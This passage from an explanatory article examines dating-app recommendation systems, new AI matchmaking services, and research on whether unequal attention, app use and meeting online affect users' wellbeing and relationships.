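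Other companies are moving in the same direction. Justin McLeod, who left Hinge at the end of 2025, has raised $18 million from investors including Match Group for Overtone, a matchmaking service that uses AI and voice to provide what the company calls "highly curated introductions". In August 2026 Fullerton reported that Overtone would launch later that year in selected places, without the usual profiles or the need to juggle several chats. McLeod had said more about what Overtone would leave out than about how it would choose whom to introduce.

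Grindr, an app used mainly by gay men, launched Edge, a $120-a-month service that assesses compatibility and recommends dates. Few people will subscribe at that price. If subscribers get the first pick of promising dates, other users could lose exposure without knowing why, as they can when someone else buys a boost.

Tinder has taken a different approach with events, where people meet over pickleball or a trivia quiz. An event doesn't need a ranking to decide who sees whom, because everybody is in the same room. Tinder has held more than 60 since March 2026, mostly in Los Angeles, where 71% of eligible users aged 18 to 24 looked at the Events tab. That figure doesn't measure attendance, and neither Match Group nor Quiroz-Gutierrez says how many people attended or met somebody they liked.

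### People who want different things

The number of dates would be a poor measure for users who don't want to go on any. Tinder's staff now work with two imaginary users, Abby the anxious romantic and Jasmine the joyful butterfly. Jasmine might enjoy three weeks of flirting that doesn't lead to a date, even though it would waste Abby's time. George Arison, Grindr's chief executive, told Marketplace that he considers the app a social network and wants to offer services unrelated to dating.

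An average across both groups can mislead. Suppose half of an app's users want a relationship and the other half are casual users. If 20% of the first group and 4% of the second go on a date each month, the overall rate is 12%. If a marketing campaign then brings in enough casual users to make up three-quarters of the total, the overall rate drops to 8%, although the app serves each group as well as before. An engineer looking only at the average would conclude that the recommender had got worse.

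The obvious solution is to ask people what they are looking for and judge the recommender separately for each group. Hinge already asks about relationship goals when people join. Answers change, and some people give the respectable answer instead of the true one. Asking users again a month later whether the app had helped with what they wanted from it would measure their welfare better than any count of messages.

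### Does unequal attention make people unhappy?

Unequal attention could make people who get little of it feel rejected and people who get a lot feel swamped. The Pew survey in which men felt insecure about too few matches and women felt overwhelmed suggests that both happen. But it compares men with women, so much of the difference could come from the ratio of men to women on the app, which no ranking can change. The survey also doesn't show whether women with 200 likes are unhappier than women with 20.

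It is also unclear whether inequality itself is the problem. If an app doubled everyone's likes, the Gini coefficient would stay the same, but a man who went from one match a month to two might feel much better. A more equal app on which nobody got a match would be worse for everyone. Users can't see one another's totals, so their distress seems more likely to come from getting no response than from envy.

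Surveys find that many dating-app users are unhappy but don't identify the cause. In July 2026, Clarity Check asked nearly 9,000 people, and 58% had deleted a dating app because they found it "emotionally draining". The company sells reverse lookups for checking strangers, so it has some interest in the result, and rude or dull messages could drain people as easily as a lack of likes. In *Bored ghosts in the dating app assemblage*, Narr and Luong trace part of the problem to design. From in-depth interviews and a close examination of the apps, they argue that Tinder and Bumble foster boredom, which goes together with ghosting, or ending contact without explanation. Interviews are a good way to discover such a link but can't measure its size.

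In *Swipe-based dating applications use and its association with mental health outcomes*, Holtzhausen, Fitzgerald and colleagues (2020) surveyed 437 adults, about 30% of whom were using swiping apps. After adjusting for age, gender and sexual orientation, users' odds of psychological distress (the chance of having it divided by the chance of not having it) were 2.5 times those of non-users. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.3 to 4.8, so the link could be modest or very strong. People who had used the apps for longer or more often were also more distressed.

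Because the survey was done only once, it can't show which came first. Lonely or recently separated people may turn to dating apps, and people who soon find someone stop using them, so those left to survey are unhappier. When the researchers asked users directly about self-esteem, 40% reported a positive effect and 29% a negative one.

Better causal evidence comes from Tinder's launch at American universities. Tinder first marketed itself through fraternities and sororities, so Büyükeren, Makarin and Xiong (2022), in *The Impact of Dating Apps on Young Adults*, compared students in these organisations with other students before and after the launch. Sexual activity rose sharply and stayed higher, with little effect on long-term relationships. Inequality in dating outcomes also rose, especially among men, as did sexual assault and sexually transmitted infections. Yet students' mental health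 did not get worse on average, and may have improved among women.

This is the most direct evidence here on whether greater inequality makes people unhappier, and it doesn't support the view that inequality must do so. But the average could hide opposite effects if Tinder made the men who did well on it happier and the men who didn't unhappier. The study also measures the effect of Tinder's arrival among students more than a decade ago. Changing an existing app's ranking today, for users who have few other ways of meeting people, might have quite different effects.

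Overload has some experimental support. Pronk and Denissen (2020), in *A Rejection Mind-Set*, had people judge a series of potential partners, some hypothetical and some real. The chance of accepting a profile fell by 27% on average from the first to the last. People became less satisfied with the pictures and more pessimistic about their own chances, and women became less likely to get a match.

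Profiles shown late in a session are therefore at a disadvantage, whoever is in them. An app that always shows popular people first gives them fresher viewers as well as more of them. But the participants were judging profiles, and getting messages from hundreds of people is a different experience, which may be flattering at first but exhausting after a month. A trial of CoupLink's cap could have tested this by asking the busiest women how they felt with fewer matches, but its registered outcomes cover only behaviour on the app.

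### The relationships that follow

For people who want a partner, the best test of a dating app is whether they find one and are happy together. Tokyo's government runs a dating app that had produced 285 married couples by August 2026, according to Fullerton. Marriage is presumably what its users wanted, but calculating a success rate would also require the number of people who tried the app and stayed single.

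Larger studies that compare couples by where they met have produced conflicting results. *Marital satisfaction and break-ups differ across on-line and off-line meeting venues* (Cacioppo et al., 2013) reports a survey of 19,131 Americans who had married between 2005 and 2012. Among those who had met online, 5.96% had separated or divorced, compared with 7.67% of the rest. Among those still married, the ones who had met online were slightly more satisfied, with an average score of 5.64 against 5.48. The dating company eHarmony paid for the survey, and nearly all of these couples met before swiping apps existed.

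Kowal and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *Meeting partners online is related to lower relationship satisfaction and love*, a study of 6,646 partnered people in 50 countries. Those who had met online were less satisfied with their relationships and less in love. Neither result shows that meeting online made relationships better or worse, because people who meet online differ from those who meet through friends in ways that surveys only partly measure, such as how eager they were to settle down.

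Both studies also leave out anyone who never found a partner. If an app introduced only its most popular users to each other, the resulting couples might be delighted and rate it highly in a survey. But a survey of couples would not include the users who stayed single after the app showed them to hardly anyone.
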